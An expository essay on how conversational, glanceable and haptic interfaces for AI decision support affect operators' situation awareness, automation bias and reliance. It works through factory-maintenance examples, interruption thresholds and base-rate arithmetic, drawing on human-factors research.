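# Conversational and unobtrusive interfaces for AI decision support, and the risk of showing machine results without their context

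## What decision-support interfaces do and how people err with them

In decision support, a computer system supplies information, alerts or recommendations, and a person makes the decision. Pilots, clinicians, analysts and managers use these systems, and AI produces a growing share of the output. People have mostly read that output on screens that need their full attention. Designers now also present it through conversation, speech, small visual cues that can be read at a glance, and vibrations on the skin. These forms require less attention, but they can also convey less of the information a person needs to judge whether the machine is right.

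A factory maintenance manager with one crew free for half a day might need to decide which machine to stop so that the crew can work on it. This example is based on a task in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, in which Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked industrial managers to find the machine where reducing stoppages and downtime would most improve output and stability. The indicators to check were availability, alarm time, number of alarms, idle time, offline time and utilisation rate. In this example, a dashboard, a chat assistant and a vibrating wristband all draw on the same machine records, and the manager has only one of the three.

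### One question, three interfaces

The dashboard is a graphical interface, a screen of charts, tables, maps and controls that the operator reads and manipulates. The operator is whoever uses the system's output to decide or act, in this case the manager. She can see every machine's downtime and alarms side by side and filter by date, and the figures stay on the screen while she thinks. The dashboard doesn't give her an answer, so she has to work out which indicators matter and how to weigh them. Figliè and colleagues point out that on a dense display, many elements compete for her attention while she does this.

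With the chat assistant, the manager types her question about which machine to stop and reads "Machine 4, because of its downtime". This is a conversational interface, which lets people ask questions and get answers in natural language, typed or spoken. The software has done the searching and comparing, but she still doesn't know how it compared the machines, which one came second, or whether it took "stop" to mean a half-day service or a permanent shutdown. She can ask, but she has to think of the question first and remember earlier answers or scroll back for them.

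The way Figliè and colleagues scored this task shows how much a one-line answer can leave out. They rescaled each indicator to run from 0 to 1 within a machine's family, then added the indicators with fixed weights: 0.40 for lost availability, 0.40 for the share of time down, 0.15 for the alarm rate and 0.05 for utilisation. They also squared the sum, which doesn't change the order of the machines. In an invented example, Machine 4 has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 on those indicators, and Machine 7 has 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.9.

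$$\text{Machine 4: } 0.40(0.9) + 0.40(0.8) + 0.15(0.1) + 0.05(0.5) = 0.720$$

$$\text{Machine 7: } 0.40(0.6) + 0.40(0.7) + 0.15(1.0) + 0.05(0.9) = 0.715$$

Machine 4 wins narrowly, but with equal weights it loses clearly, 0.575 to 0.800. "Machine 4" is therefore a defensible answer but not the only one, and Figliè and colleagues acknowledge that their harder tasks may have other reasonable solutions. A manager using the dashboard would probably notice that Machine 7 has the worst alarm rate in its family and wonder about it, but a manager who sees only the chat answer has nothing to prompt that question unless the assistant also mentions the runner-up.

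The wristband is an unobtrusive interface, designed to inform the operator without taking her full attention from her main task. It uses haptic cues, which are signals she feels through her skin or body. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a real device of this kind for people who guide a robot. A motor tightens a cord to squeeze the wrist when the robot needs guidance, and six small motors around the band vibrate to mark the direction in which the person's input would help most. The paper calls these signals "low-dimensional and targeted information", which roughly describes the factory wristband's signals too. A pulse on the left side of the wrist could direct the manager to the left-hand hall, but it couldn't convey the reason or how close the decision was.

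A small screen adds a good deal of information. In *Ubiquitous Machinery Monitoring*, Müller, Baldauf and Seeliger (2022) built smartwatch and smartphone apps for workers in a running factory. The apps showed each incident with the machine's name, the time, a short title and whether it was an error or a warning. A worker can tell from this which machine to go to, but it doesn't answer the manager's question, because an incident at one machine includes no comparison with the others.

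These categories overlap. A spoken assistant is conversational, and it is also unobtrusive if the operator's eyes and hands can stay on the work. Interfaces of any form can also differ in how much of the reasoning the machine has already done. A dashboard could display "stop Machine 4" in a red box, and a chat assistant could reply with only raw figures. In practice, lighter interfaces tend to show only conclusions, because a device like a wristband has no room for anything else. This complicates almost any comparison between interfaces. When an operator with a lighter interface misses something, the cause could be the interface's form or how much of the reasoning the machine had already done.

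### Three levels of situation awareness

The manager needs what human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, calls situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents its best-known model, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

- **Perception.** The operator takes in the state of the things around her. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, gives the examples of a pilot who reads altitude and heading and an operator who watches process temperatures on a control panel. The maintenance manager notices that Machine 4 has stopped eleven times since Monday.
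- **Comprehension.** She combines what she has perceived into an account of what is going on. The stops come together with a rising spindle temperature, so a bearing is probably wearing out, and a shortage of material is not to blame.
- **Projection.** She extends that account into the near future. If nobody acts, the bearing will seize before the weekend and halt the line behind it.

Each level depends on the ones below it, and the interfaces support them differently. The dashboard supplies information for perception and leaves comprehension and projection to the manager. The chat assistant's answer, "Machine 4", is a conclusion that a person would normally reach after going through all three levels, but the manager receives it without going through any. If the real problem is a shortage of material, she would have trouble noticing, since she never saw the stops or the temperature. The wristband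 gives her only a fragment of perception, because it signals that something needs her attention without showing what or where.

Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can take in and interpret, which is a reason to doubt that more information on the screen means better awareness. A manager who spends ten minutes at a dashboard can miss a grinding noise from the next hall. If she got a pulse on the wrist instead, she might know less about the alert but more about the factory. Whether she "understands less" therefore depends partly on whether she is supposed to understand the machine's result or the whole situation in which she has to use it.

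### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available information. Suppose a technician tells the manager that Machine 7 sounds wrong, while the assistant recommends Machine 4. If she dismisses the technician's report simply because the recommendation came from the system, she is showing automation bias, even if Machine 4 turns out to be the better choice.

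When the system is wrong, the bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice. For example, a faulty sensor logs Machine 4 as offline for most of the week, the assistant recommends stopping it, and the manager does so even though the shift log on her desk shows a full week of production. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. This happens when oil pressure in Machine 9 falls slowly, but the monitoring software has no rule for slow falls, so the wristband does not vibrate and the manager walks past a gauge she would once have read.

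Complacency means checking a machine's output too little, usually because the operator considers it reliable. After months of correct alerts, for example, the manager stops checking the gauges each morning. Complacency describes how she monitors, so she can be complacent for a long time before a fault occurs and leads to an error. Complacency and automation bias overlap heavily, and some researchers want to merge them into one concept. But complacency concerns where the operator directs her attention, while automation bias concerns what she does with conflicting evidence once she has it. The distinction is useful here because an interface that saves attention most directly affects complacency.

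Omission errors deserve particular care with unobtrusive interfaces because the absence of a signal is hard to interpret. In the system that Müller and colleagues built, software checked each machine's data against a set of rules, and workers chose which machines' incidents they wanted to receive on a watch. If the watch showed no alert, the machine could be running well, but it could also be that no rule covered the fault, the worker had never selected that machine, or the message was lost. The worker could not tell these cases apart from the watch alone. A dashboard at least shows missing data as a gap in a curve, although someone has to be looking at it to notice.

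How often people make these errors, and under what conditions, is a matter for experiments.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers also sort these outcomes by whether the advice was right and whether the operator followed it. The table gives the common terms, with the more descriptive labels from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) in brackets.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
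|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Underreliance (detrimental override) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective override) |

A commission error is overreliance. An omission error is harder to classify because the machine gave no advice, but it also counts as overreliance if a missing alert is treated as implicit advice that all is well, which the operator wrongly accepted. A manager who ignores a true alarm because she has had so many false ones shows underreliance.

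*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone can rely on a system without trusting it, as when a manager follows its advice because she has no time for anything else.

Counting the cases of appropriate reliance in the table, where people follow right advice or reject wrong advice, can mislead. If 75 of 100 recommendations are right, a manager who follows all 100 has 75 such cases. So does a manager who follows 60 of the 75 right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Yet the first never told good advice from bad, while the second did so fairly often. For this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also reports separate rates for how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. In this invented example, the rates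 are 100% and 0% for the first manager and 80% and 60% for the second. An interface that merely makes people more compliant will raise the total whenever the machine is usually right, so the total alone is poor evidence that an interface helps people judge advice.

People can also agree with advice by coincidence. If the manager had already settled on Machine 4 before the assistant recommended it, her choice reveals little about the advice's influence. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter approach, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, that looks only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. To measure either, the experimenter has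 to ask for an answer before showing the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of this work to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. This arrangement suits a chat assistant that the manager consults after some thought, but it suits a wristband poorly because the pulse arrives unasked, usually before she has formed an answer.

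### The question, and the evidence that bears on it

The central question is whether operators understand less of what a machine reports when its interface requires less attention. Even if they do, that interface isn't necessarily worse, since they might still decide well as long as the advice is nearly always right. Lower mental workload, the mental effort that a task demands, doesn't by itself show that an interface is better either. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six rating scales, and an operator can report low effort because the interface is good or because she has stopped checking.

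Theory can explain why a given form of interface should help with one task and hurt with another, and so predict where problems will appear. It can't give the size of the effect, but experiments can, because the experimenter assigns the interfaces and knows which advice was wrong. However, experiments can be unrealistic. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI.

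Accident reports and records of deployed systems come from trained people with something at stake. They rarely show what would have happened with a different interface, and accident reports also leave out the many days when the same interface caused no harm.

Interviews reveal reasons and workarounds that logs do not record. Müller and colleagues, for instance, equipped 11 factory workers for more than four weeks and held 22 individual interviews and two focus groups. But an operator cannot describe an omission error she never discovered, and her explanation of what made an interface hard to use remains a hypothesis until someone tests it. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports that participants mentioned their familiarity with dashboards, their skill at phrasing requests and their knowledge of the domain. It does not claim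 that any of these systematically affects workload or performance, because its only evidence was the participants' accounts.

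## Theory: designing interfaces that take less attention

A dashboard informs an operator only while she looks at it, and many operators have little attention to spare from their other tasks. The UK Ministry of Defence's paper on future forces, *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018), puts working memory at about seven items, or two to three if the items keep changing. It also describes trials from 2016 in which operators coped with up to four or five systems at once, provided that none of the systems needed concentration. Operators could manage four video feeds from drones circling an area, but an operator flying a single drone through complex terrain while avoiding threats gave it all her attention and ignored the other systems, intentionally or not.

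More screens don't help someone in that position, because each one competes for their attention. A single Reaper drone flight already produced 20 to 40 laptops' worth of data when the ministry wrote. Designers have therefore looked for ways to inform people who are busy with something else.

### Calm technology

Weiser and Brown (1996), of Xerox's research centre PARC, made an early proposal in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*. They argued that a personal computer occupies its user's attention, which becomes unworkable once each person has many computers. Their alternative relies on the periphery, which they define as what people are "attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver notices an odd engine noise at once, even if she wasn't listening to the engine. Calm technology keeps information at the edge of attention, lets it move to the centre when it matters and then lets it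 go back.

Their best-known example is the Dangling String, which the artist Natalie Jeremijenko made from eight feet of plastic cord and a small motor. The motor hung from a hallway ceiling and connected to a nearby network cable, so that passing data made it twitch. The string twitched every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled when it was busy, making a noise that people could hear from their offices.

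Even light traffic makes the string twitch, so if it hangs completely still, the traffic has stopped or the device has broken. The factory smartwatch described earlier gave no such regular signal, so a worker who received no alert couldn't tell whether the machine was healthy or a message had been lost. A peripheral display that always shows a little activity avoids some of that ambiguity.

The string conveys only the amount of traffic, though, so someone who hears it whirling can't tell whose data is passing or whether it should be. Weiser and Brown claim that people gain control by moving something from the periphery to the centre of their attention. This is true of an engine, which a driver can inspect, but someone who attends fully to the string still learns only how much traffic there is. The details are on another device, and the designer has to provide a way to reach them.

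They also insist that the individual should decide when something moves to the centre of attention. An office with a window onto the hallway lets its occupant notice a waiting colleague and finish her call first. In an open-plan office, a colleague standing by her desk demands a response. By this standard, an alert that seizes attention isn't calm, even if it is small and quiet.

Weiser and Brown offer examples but no experiments, and they say that not all technology should be calm. Two weaknesses matter for decision support. A driver recognises an odd engine noise because she has spent hundreds of hours hearing the normal one, but an operator facing a rare fault has no such experience. The string became calm because people stopped noticing it, and people can miss a warning for the same reason.

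Later designers have read the idea more narrowly. Amber Case turned it into a set of principles in 2015. According to *Principles of Calm Technology*, they include that technology should require as little attention as possible and give people what they need "and nothing more". *The Ambient Revolution*, a blog post by the design consultancy IDEO, now argues for calm technology in AI products. But Weiser and Brown wanted more detail in the periphery. They preferred a video conference to a telephone call because it adds posture and facial expression without demanding much more attention. The two approaches are very different for an operator who has to judge a machine's result. To show only what the operator needs, the designer must know in advance what that will be, which is hardest in the cases where the machine is wrong.

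### Multiple resource theory

Calm technology doesn't explain which signals people can take in while doing something else. Multiple resource theory does, at least in part. In Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), the psychologist who developed the theory recounts how earlier work treated attention as a single pool of effort that all tasks share. That view had trouble with a recurring result: sometimes making one task harder did no damage to another task that a person was doing at the same time. After comparing more than 50 studies, he concluded that people have several partly separate resources, and that two tasks interfere more if they need the same ones. His model has four dimensions:

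- **Stage.** Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code.** Spatial work uses different resources from work with words.
- **Modality.** Hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- **Visual channel.** Focal vision, which people need for reading and recognising objects, is separate from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and supports orientation and movement.

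Wickens also gives a simple way to score the interference between two tasks. Each task gets a demand score of 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. The designer adds the two scores, plus one point for every dimension on which the tasks use the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8.

Suppose a technician is reading a repair procedure when an alert arrives, and both tasks are easy. A text alert overlaps with her reading on all four dimensions and scores 2 + 4 = 6. The same words spoken aloud overlap on stage and code, for a score of 4. A beep from the left that marks the left-hand machine is spatial, so it overlaps only on stage and scores 3. If she is instead lining up a part by eye, which is spatial work, the spoken words drop to 3 and the directional beep rises to 4. On this scoring, which channel interferes least depends on what the operator is doing when the signal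 arrives.

By the same arithmetic, adding an explanation to an alert can raise its score. If the reasons are difficult rather than easy to follow, the spoken message to the technician who is reading scores 5 instead of 4. The designer then loses half of the two points saved by replacing the short text alert with speech.

The model has some experimental support. Horrey and Wickens tested a version of it in a driving simulator, combining three levels of road difficulty with three ways of presenting a second task: by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower display. The model accounted for 98% of the variance in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92% in how well they did the second task. However, nine conditions are few points to fit, and the model predicted lane keeping badly. Wickens attributes this to that version leaving out ambient vision, which lets a driver stay in lane while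 glancing down, and to drivers protecting lane keeping at the expense of everything else.

Wickens acknowledges several limits to the theory. Tasks that use separate resources can still interfere with each other, since a spoken message and a written one both compete for perception and language. The model can compare interfaces but can't establish that any of them is safe enough. It matters mostly when people are overloaded, so an analyst with a light workload has little to gain from replacing her screen with speech. Sounds can also distract people from a more important task, and people don't always divide their attention sensibly even when the tasks use different senses, as drivers on the phone show.

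The model does not yet include touch, which Wickens lists among the additions still to make. The theoretical case for a vibrating wristband therefore rests on an analogy with hearing, which experiments with speech and haptic cues must test. The theory also predicts only how much a signal interferes with other tasks, so a beep can score very well because it tells the operator almost nothing.

### When to interrupt

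Even a well-chosen signal takes some attention, so a system needs a rule for when to send one. Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, derived such a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start an action. His test case, LookOut, read each email a user opened, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting, and decided whether to bring up her calendar. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

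The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. For an alert, there are four possible outcomes: the message matters or it doesn't, and the system interrupts or it stays silent. Let $p$ be the probability that the message matters and $u$ the value of each outcome to the operator. Then

$$EU(\text{interrupt}) = p\,u(\text{interrupt, matters}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{interrupt, doesn't matter})$$

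$$EU(\text{silence}) = p\,u(\text{silence, matters}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{silence, doesn't matter})$$

Let $C_{miss}$ be the value lost by staying silent when the message matters, and $C_{int}$ the value lost by interrupting when it doesn't. Interrupting is then better whenever $p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{int}$, which gives the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{C_{int}}{C_{int} + C_{miss}}$$

The numbers here are illustrative. If a missed message does 9 units of harm and a needless interruption does 1, the system should interrupt when the probability that the message matters exceeds 1/10, or 0.10. If the operator is busy and a needless interruption does 3 units of harm, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 0.25. If the system instead uses a gentle cue that does 0.25 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03. The system should then send a cue even if 36 out of 37 such messages turn out not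 to matter.

Being busy can raise or lower the threshold. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when a user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, but that a rushed user may lose more if help doesn't come, which lowers it. If the harm from a missed message and the harm from an interruption both triple when the operator is busy, the calculation is 3/30 and the threshold is back at 0.10. A system that holds back messages whenever its operator looks busy accounts only for the harm of interrupting her.

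The difficulty in using the formula is that someone has to supply the costs. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the thresholds directly. A survey by Rosenthal and colleagues, described in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), found that some people didn't mind mobile phone interruptions at work, while others found them very disruptive. A single setting for a whole control room would therefore be wrong for many of the people in it.

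A system can also wait before interrupting. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel weighed the disruption of an immediate alert against the harm of deferring it, and estimated the disruption from what the user was probably paying attention to. For LookOut, which used a simpler version, Horvitz recorded how long several users read an email before they opened the calendar themselves. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a limit, so he delayed the software's offers to match.

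### How cheap cues lose information

Because a gentle cue takes so little attention, its threshold justifies sending many cues about messages that turn out not to matter, which makes the average cue less informative to the operator. In another invented example, a system handles 1,000 messages: 20 have a 50% chance of mattering, 80 have a 15% chance, 400 have a 5% chance and 500 have a 1% chance. On average, 47 will matter. The table shows how large the effect can be by applying the three thresholds, with a missed message counted as a loss of 9 in each case.

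| Signal | Cost of a needless signal | Threshold | Signals sent | Sent signals that matter | Important messages not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption, busy operator | 3 | 0.25 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 37 |
| Interruption, ordinary conditions | 1 | 0.10 | 100 | 22 (22%) | 25 |
| Gentle cue | 0.25 | 0.03 | 500 | 42 (8%) | 5 |

Gentle cues do much better by the rule's own measure, which adds up the penalties for needless signals and missed messages. The total is about 160 for gentle cues and 303 for ordinary interruptions. Users can also trust silence more with gentle cues, because only 1% of the messages held back matter, compared with nearly 3% with ordinary interruptions.

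But this assumes that the operator responds to every cue, when 92% of them are false. The rule treats each message separately, with no term for how past false cues affect her willingness to look at the next one. In this example, assuming she responds to every ordinary interruption, the gentle cues are better only if she responds to more than about 62% of them. Below that share, the harm from ignored messages outweighs the benefit of less disruptive signals. A designer who measures only how annoying each cue is will miss this harm, because it appears later as omission errors. Finding out how many cues people actually ignore requires deployment records, such as those on clinical alerts.

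### Design principles

These theories suggest a few practical principles, most of which appear in some form in official guidance from 2018. In the United States, MITRE, which runs research centres for the federal government, published the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). It sets out general requirements drawn from the research literature, which engineers then adapt to a particular system. Joint Concept Note 1/18 describes what British forces might need in the years up to 2035, so it contains less guidance on how to build an interface.

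**Graded urgency.** A system with only one signal must send it either too often or too rarely. Horvitz avoided this by giving LookOut a third option, asking the user whether she wanted help. Asking disturbs her less than acting when she doesn't want help, but delays her when she does, so it is best at middling probabilities. The same idea works for alerts. The earlier penalties were 9 for a missed message, 1 for a needless interruption and 0.25 for a needless cue. We now add a penalty of 1 for the delay when an important message arrives first as a cue. The system should then stay silent when the probability that a message is important is below about 0.03, send a cue between 0.03 and 0.43, and interrupt above 0.43. In the example of 1,000 messages, the operator would get 20 interruptions, half of which matter, and 480 cues, of which about 7% do. Most cues would still be for unimportant messages,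 but they would no longer make the interruptions less reliable.

McDermott and colleagues likewise require a system to emphasise information according to its importance. One of their examples is a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft that displays two chevrons, which move closer together as automatic intervention approaches and touch when the aircraft pulls up. The pilot can see how much time is left without reading a number. McDermott and colleagues also advise designers to minimise false alarms so that operators learn how far to trust the system. The threshold rule instead minimises overall loss, which can mean accepting a great many false alarms when a cue takes little attention. The rule is the better choice unless false alarms soon lead operators to stop responding.

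Wickens's scoring favours whichever sense and code the main task leaves free, but the signal must also be able to carry the message. A vibration can alert a technician that something needs her attention, and perhaps indicate on which side. A short spoken sentence can name the machine and the fault. She still needs a screen to compare six machines on several indicators, because she would have to remember the figures if she heard them. McDermott and colleagues require displays that people can scan quickly, with the calculations already done, and the UK Ministry of Defence wants controls that are intuitive and impose a low cognitive load. These requirements set a goal, but Wickens's scoring would be more helpful to a designer choosing between a voice and a buzzer.

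An interface can start with a small cue and let the user move from it to the detail. In LookOut's manual mode, a red check mark appeared on a small icon when the software would otherwise have acted. The user could ignore it, hover over the icon to read a summary of the proposed action, or click to start that action. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user find the day. This is a simple way to show uncertainty, because the software's answer is only as precise as its evidence. A maintenance assistant could do the same by naming only the hall when it isn't sure which machine is involved.

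The MITRE guide applies this principle to more serious decisions. An operator who learns that a satellite has left its usual pattern can open a comparison with its normal behaviour, and a planner can look up how much weight a calculation gave to each factor. McDermott and colleagues also want operators to be able to see the sources, how certain they are and when the system last updated them. In another of their examples, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and tells the pilot that it didn't consider the wind. That warning is short enough that it would fit on a watch or in a spoken message. A light interface can therefore include some of the most important context, if the designer has decided in advance which limitation the operator most needs to know about. The operator has to open the rest herself, and a confident cue gives her little reason to do so.

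**Operator control over timing.** Weiser and Brown wanted people to decide when information moves to the centre of their attention, and Horvitz let users set thresholds and dismiss an offer by saying "not now". The MITRE guide says that users should be able to change their notification settings, but it also requires systems to judge when a person can be interrupted. These two requirements can conflict. In one example, an assistant waits two minutes before reporting new sensor data because the operator is carrying out a life-critical procedure, but it interrupts at once if she misses a critical step. Complete control would let her silence that warning too. Settings that make a system bearable in routine use can cause an omission error when something goes wrong, so some alerts need to be outside the operator's control, and the designer has to keep them few.

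The ministry's note focuses more on the machine's role. It calls for systems that monitor operators' workload and take over tasks when people become overloaded, with alerts early enough for someone to understand the problem, decide and act. It predicts that technology will move from banks of switches, keyboards and screens towards an AI avatar and a three-dimensional picture that shows "only useful pre-filtered elements" of the incoming data.

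Two other passages in the note are hard to reconcile with that picture. In the first, the ministry observes that people who only monitor a system pay poor attention to it, and that unengaged people find it very hard to become alert and grasp the situation in a crisis. People stay more engaged when they are searching or exploring, so the ministry recommends building interfaces around those activities. An interface that leaves the operator alone until something goes wrong does not keep her engaged in this way. In the second passage, the ministry warns against letting AI filter information until only one rational choice remains, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision". It proposes to address this through standards, assurance and certification. A designer has to deal with the problem earlier, when deciding which results to show the operator and what to show with them, because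 pre-filtering saves attention by removing the material she would need to notice that another choice existed.

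## Theory: how the form of a result changes what is understood

An interface affects both how much attention an operator spends on a result and what she believes about it afterwards. It can leave out information she needs to judge the result, or present that information in an order or layout that makes it hard to use.

### The parts of a result's context

The context of a result is the information someone needs to judge it. It has at least five parts, and omitting each part makes a different mistake likely. The table applies the five parts to the earlier advice to stop Machine 4 for half a day, using invented details.

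| Part of the context | What it could add to "stop Machine 4" | What the operator gets wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the inputs | The downtime figures come from one sensor and are three days old | She sends the crew to a fault that someone fixed yesterday |
| Uncertainty | Machine 4 scores 0.720, give or take 0.05 | She treats a near tie as a clear result and overrules a technician who knows the machines |
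| Base rate | In a normal week, one machine in 100 has a serious fault | She mistakes the system's accuracy for the probability that this machine is faulty |
| Rejected alternatives | Machine 7 came second with 0.715 | She never considers Machine 7, although the crew already has the parts for it |
| Conditions of testing | Engineers tested the system on machines that cut steel, and Machine 4 now cuts titanium | She relies on a good record that doesn't cover this case |

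These parts depend on one another. The margin of 0.05 matters because Machine 7 is only 0.005 behind, and it would hardly matter if the runner-up had scored 0.4. The operator can discover some of these parts herself. If she walks over to Machine 4 and finds it running normally, she has good reason to suspect that the data are old. But she can't discover the base rate by inspecting one alert, because the base rate describes everything the system checks.

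### What "95% accurate" means for a single alert

Suppose that a detector screens 10,000 items, which could be bags, bank transfers or X-rays, and that 100 of them are real targets. The detector catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 items. It therefore raises 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, and the probability that a flagged item is a real target is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 0.16$$

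or about one in six.

The message "match found, 95% accurate" would be true of this detector, which catches 95% of the targets and correctly passes 95% of the other items. But an operator looking at a flagged item needs to know how likely it is to be a target, and she will probably assume the likelihood is 95%. It is only 16%, because harmless items outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so among 10,000 items the detector flags 495 harmless ones and 95 targets. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here because a broken detector that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

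Adding a few words to the message, so that it reads "match found; about one in six of these alerts is real", will change how the operator behaves. If alerts arrive in random order, there is about a 42% chance that the first five will all be false. An operator who expects one real target in six alerts would see nothing strange in that, but one who believes that each alert is 95% likely to be real would put the chance at about 3 in 10 million. She could reasonably conclude that the detector is broken and start to ignore it. The misleading 95% figure can therefore cause overreliance at first and underreliance later.

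The better message can also mislead, because "one in six" sounds like a bad detector. But the operator would find 95 of the 100 targets by checking the 590 flagged items, while she would have to check about 9,500 items at random to find as many.

The figure is also valid only where 1% of the items are targets. The table shows the same detector at work on other mixtures.

| Real targets among 10,000 items | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
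|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

An alert is 95% likely to be real only in the last row, where half of the items are targets. Developers use such balanced sets, and Horvitz trained LookOut on one. A detector's results on a balanced set give operators little idea of how many of its alerts will be false in actual use.

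*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that this kind of reasoning is computationally simpler with counts than with probabilities. With 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, the operator only has to compare two numbers. With a base rate and two percentages, she must first multiply each percentage by the size of the right group. Experts have trouble with this too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer was after a positive screening test, given a prevalence of 0.3%, a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The answers ranged from 1% to 99%. In counts, 30 people in 10,000 have the cancer. The test finds 15 of them and wrongly flags about 300 of the others, so the right answer is 15 in 315, or about 5%.

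### Stages of automation

Whether an operator sees any of this context depends partly on how much of the work is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. None, some or all of the work at each stage can be automated. In the factory, software might gather the downtime records, combine them into a score for each machine, choose which one to stop and then stop it.

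Each stage after gathering leaves less information. Six machines with six indicators each give 36 figures at the gathering stage. Analysis reduces these to six scores, and the decision reduces the scores to one name. The scores can't be recovered from the name, since "Machine 4" could have won by 0.005 or by 0.5. With only the name, the manager can accept or reject the advice, but she has no figures to check. With a ranked list of scores, she can see a near tie, and with the indicators she can spot a machine that the system records as offline although she saw it running this morning.

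Choosing what to do also requires a judgement about how harmful each possible mistake would be, and a bare recommendation hides that too. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a bag with a 16% chance of containing a weapon is worth opening if missing a weapon does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as a needless search. If the screen shows only "open" or "pass", someone has already chosen that ratio, and the operator can't tell what it was or whether it suits the situation.

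Analysis and decision are not fully separate, however. The factory score counts lost availability more heavily than alarms, so the ranking reflects a judgment about which problems matter more. Without the weights, a list of scores looks like neutral information even though it depends on that judgment.

Researchers combine stage and level into a single "degree of automation". *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. A general master alarm has a low degree of automation, an alarm that identifies the specific problem has a higher degree, and one that also advises a response has a higher degree still. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) pooled 18 experiments to see how the degree affects people. Higher degrees improved routine performance and reduced workload, but they left operators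 less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

This gives designers a reason to show the analysis, but not a strong reason to withhold the recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants had to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with or without a recommendation and with varying amounts of extra information, some of it inaccurate. Recommendations made participants faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Participants without recommendations apparently examined the information more closely but didn't choose better as a result.

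Parasuraman and colleagues allow for recommendations. They judge a design mainly by its effect on human performance, then consider how reliable the automation is and the possible consequences of its decisions. A bare "stop Machine 4" might be adequate if the advice is nearly always right and a mistake wastes only half a day.

The loss can also affect later decisions. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that experienced operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw data, and that these help them with the next problem. A manager who receives only conclusions makes fewer of these predictions, so even if she correctly leaves a machine running on Monday, she may know less about it on Friday. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, likewise warns in its design standard that users can't stay aware of a system's state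 passively.

The four-stage model is a simplification. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four-stage model is useful for identifying what a design has removed, but not for predicting how much the loss will affect a particular operator.

### Diagrams and sentences

An interface's layout can determine what an operator concludes, even when the interface leaves nothing out. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. A spoken list of 36 machine figures and a table of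 the same figures are informationally equivalent, but finding the worst machine is much easier with the table.

Larkin and Simon distinguish sentential representations, which put their elements in a single sequence, like a text, from diagrams, which organise them by location on a surface. Their main example is a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights, which asks for the ratio between the weights. The solution takes seven inferences in either form. Larkin and Simon wrote out the inference rules and counted that a simple program searching through the problem as a list would have to check 138 elements. In the diagram, almost all the facts needed for each inference are at or next to one location, so little searching is needed.

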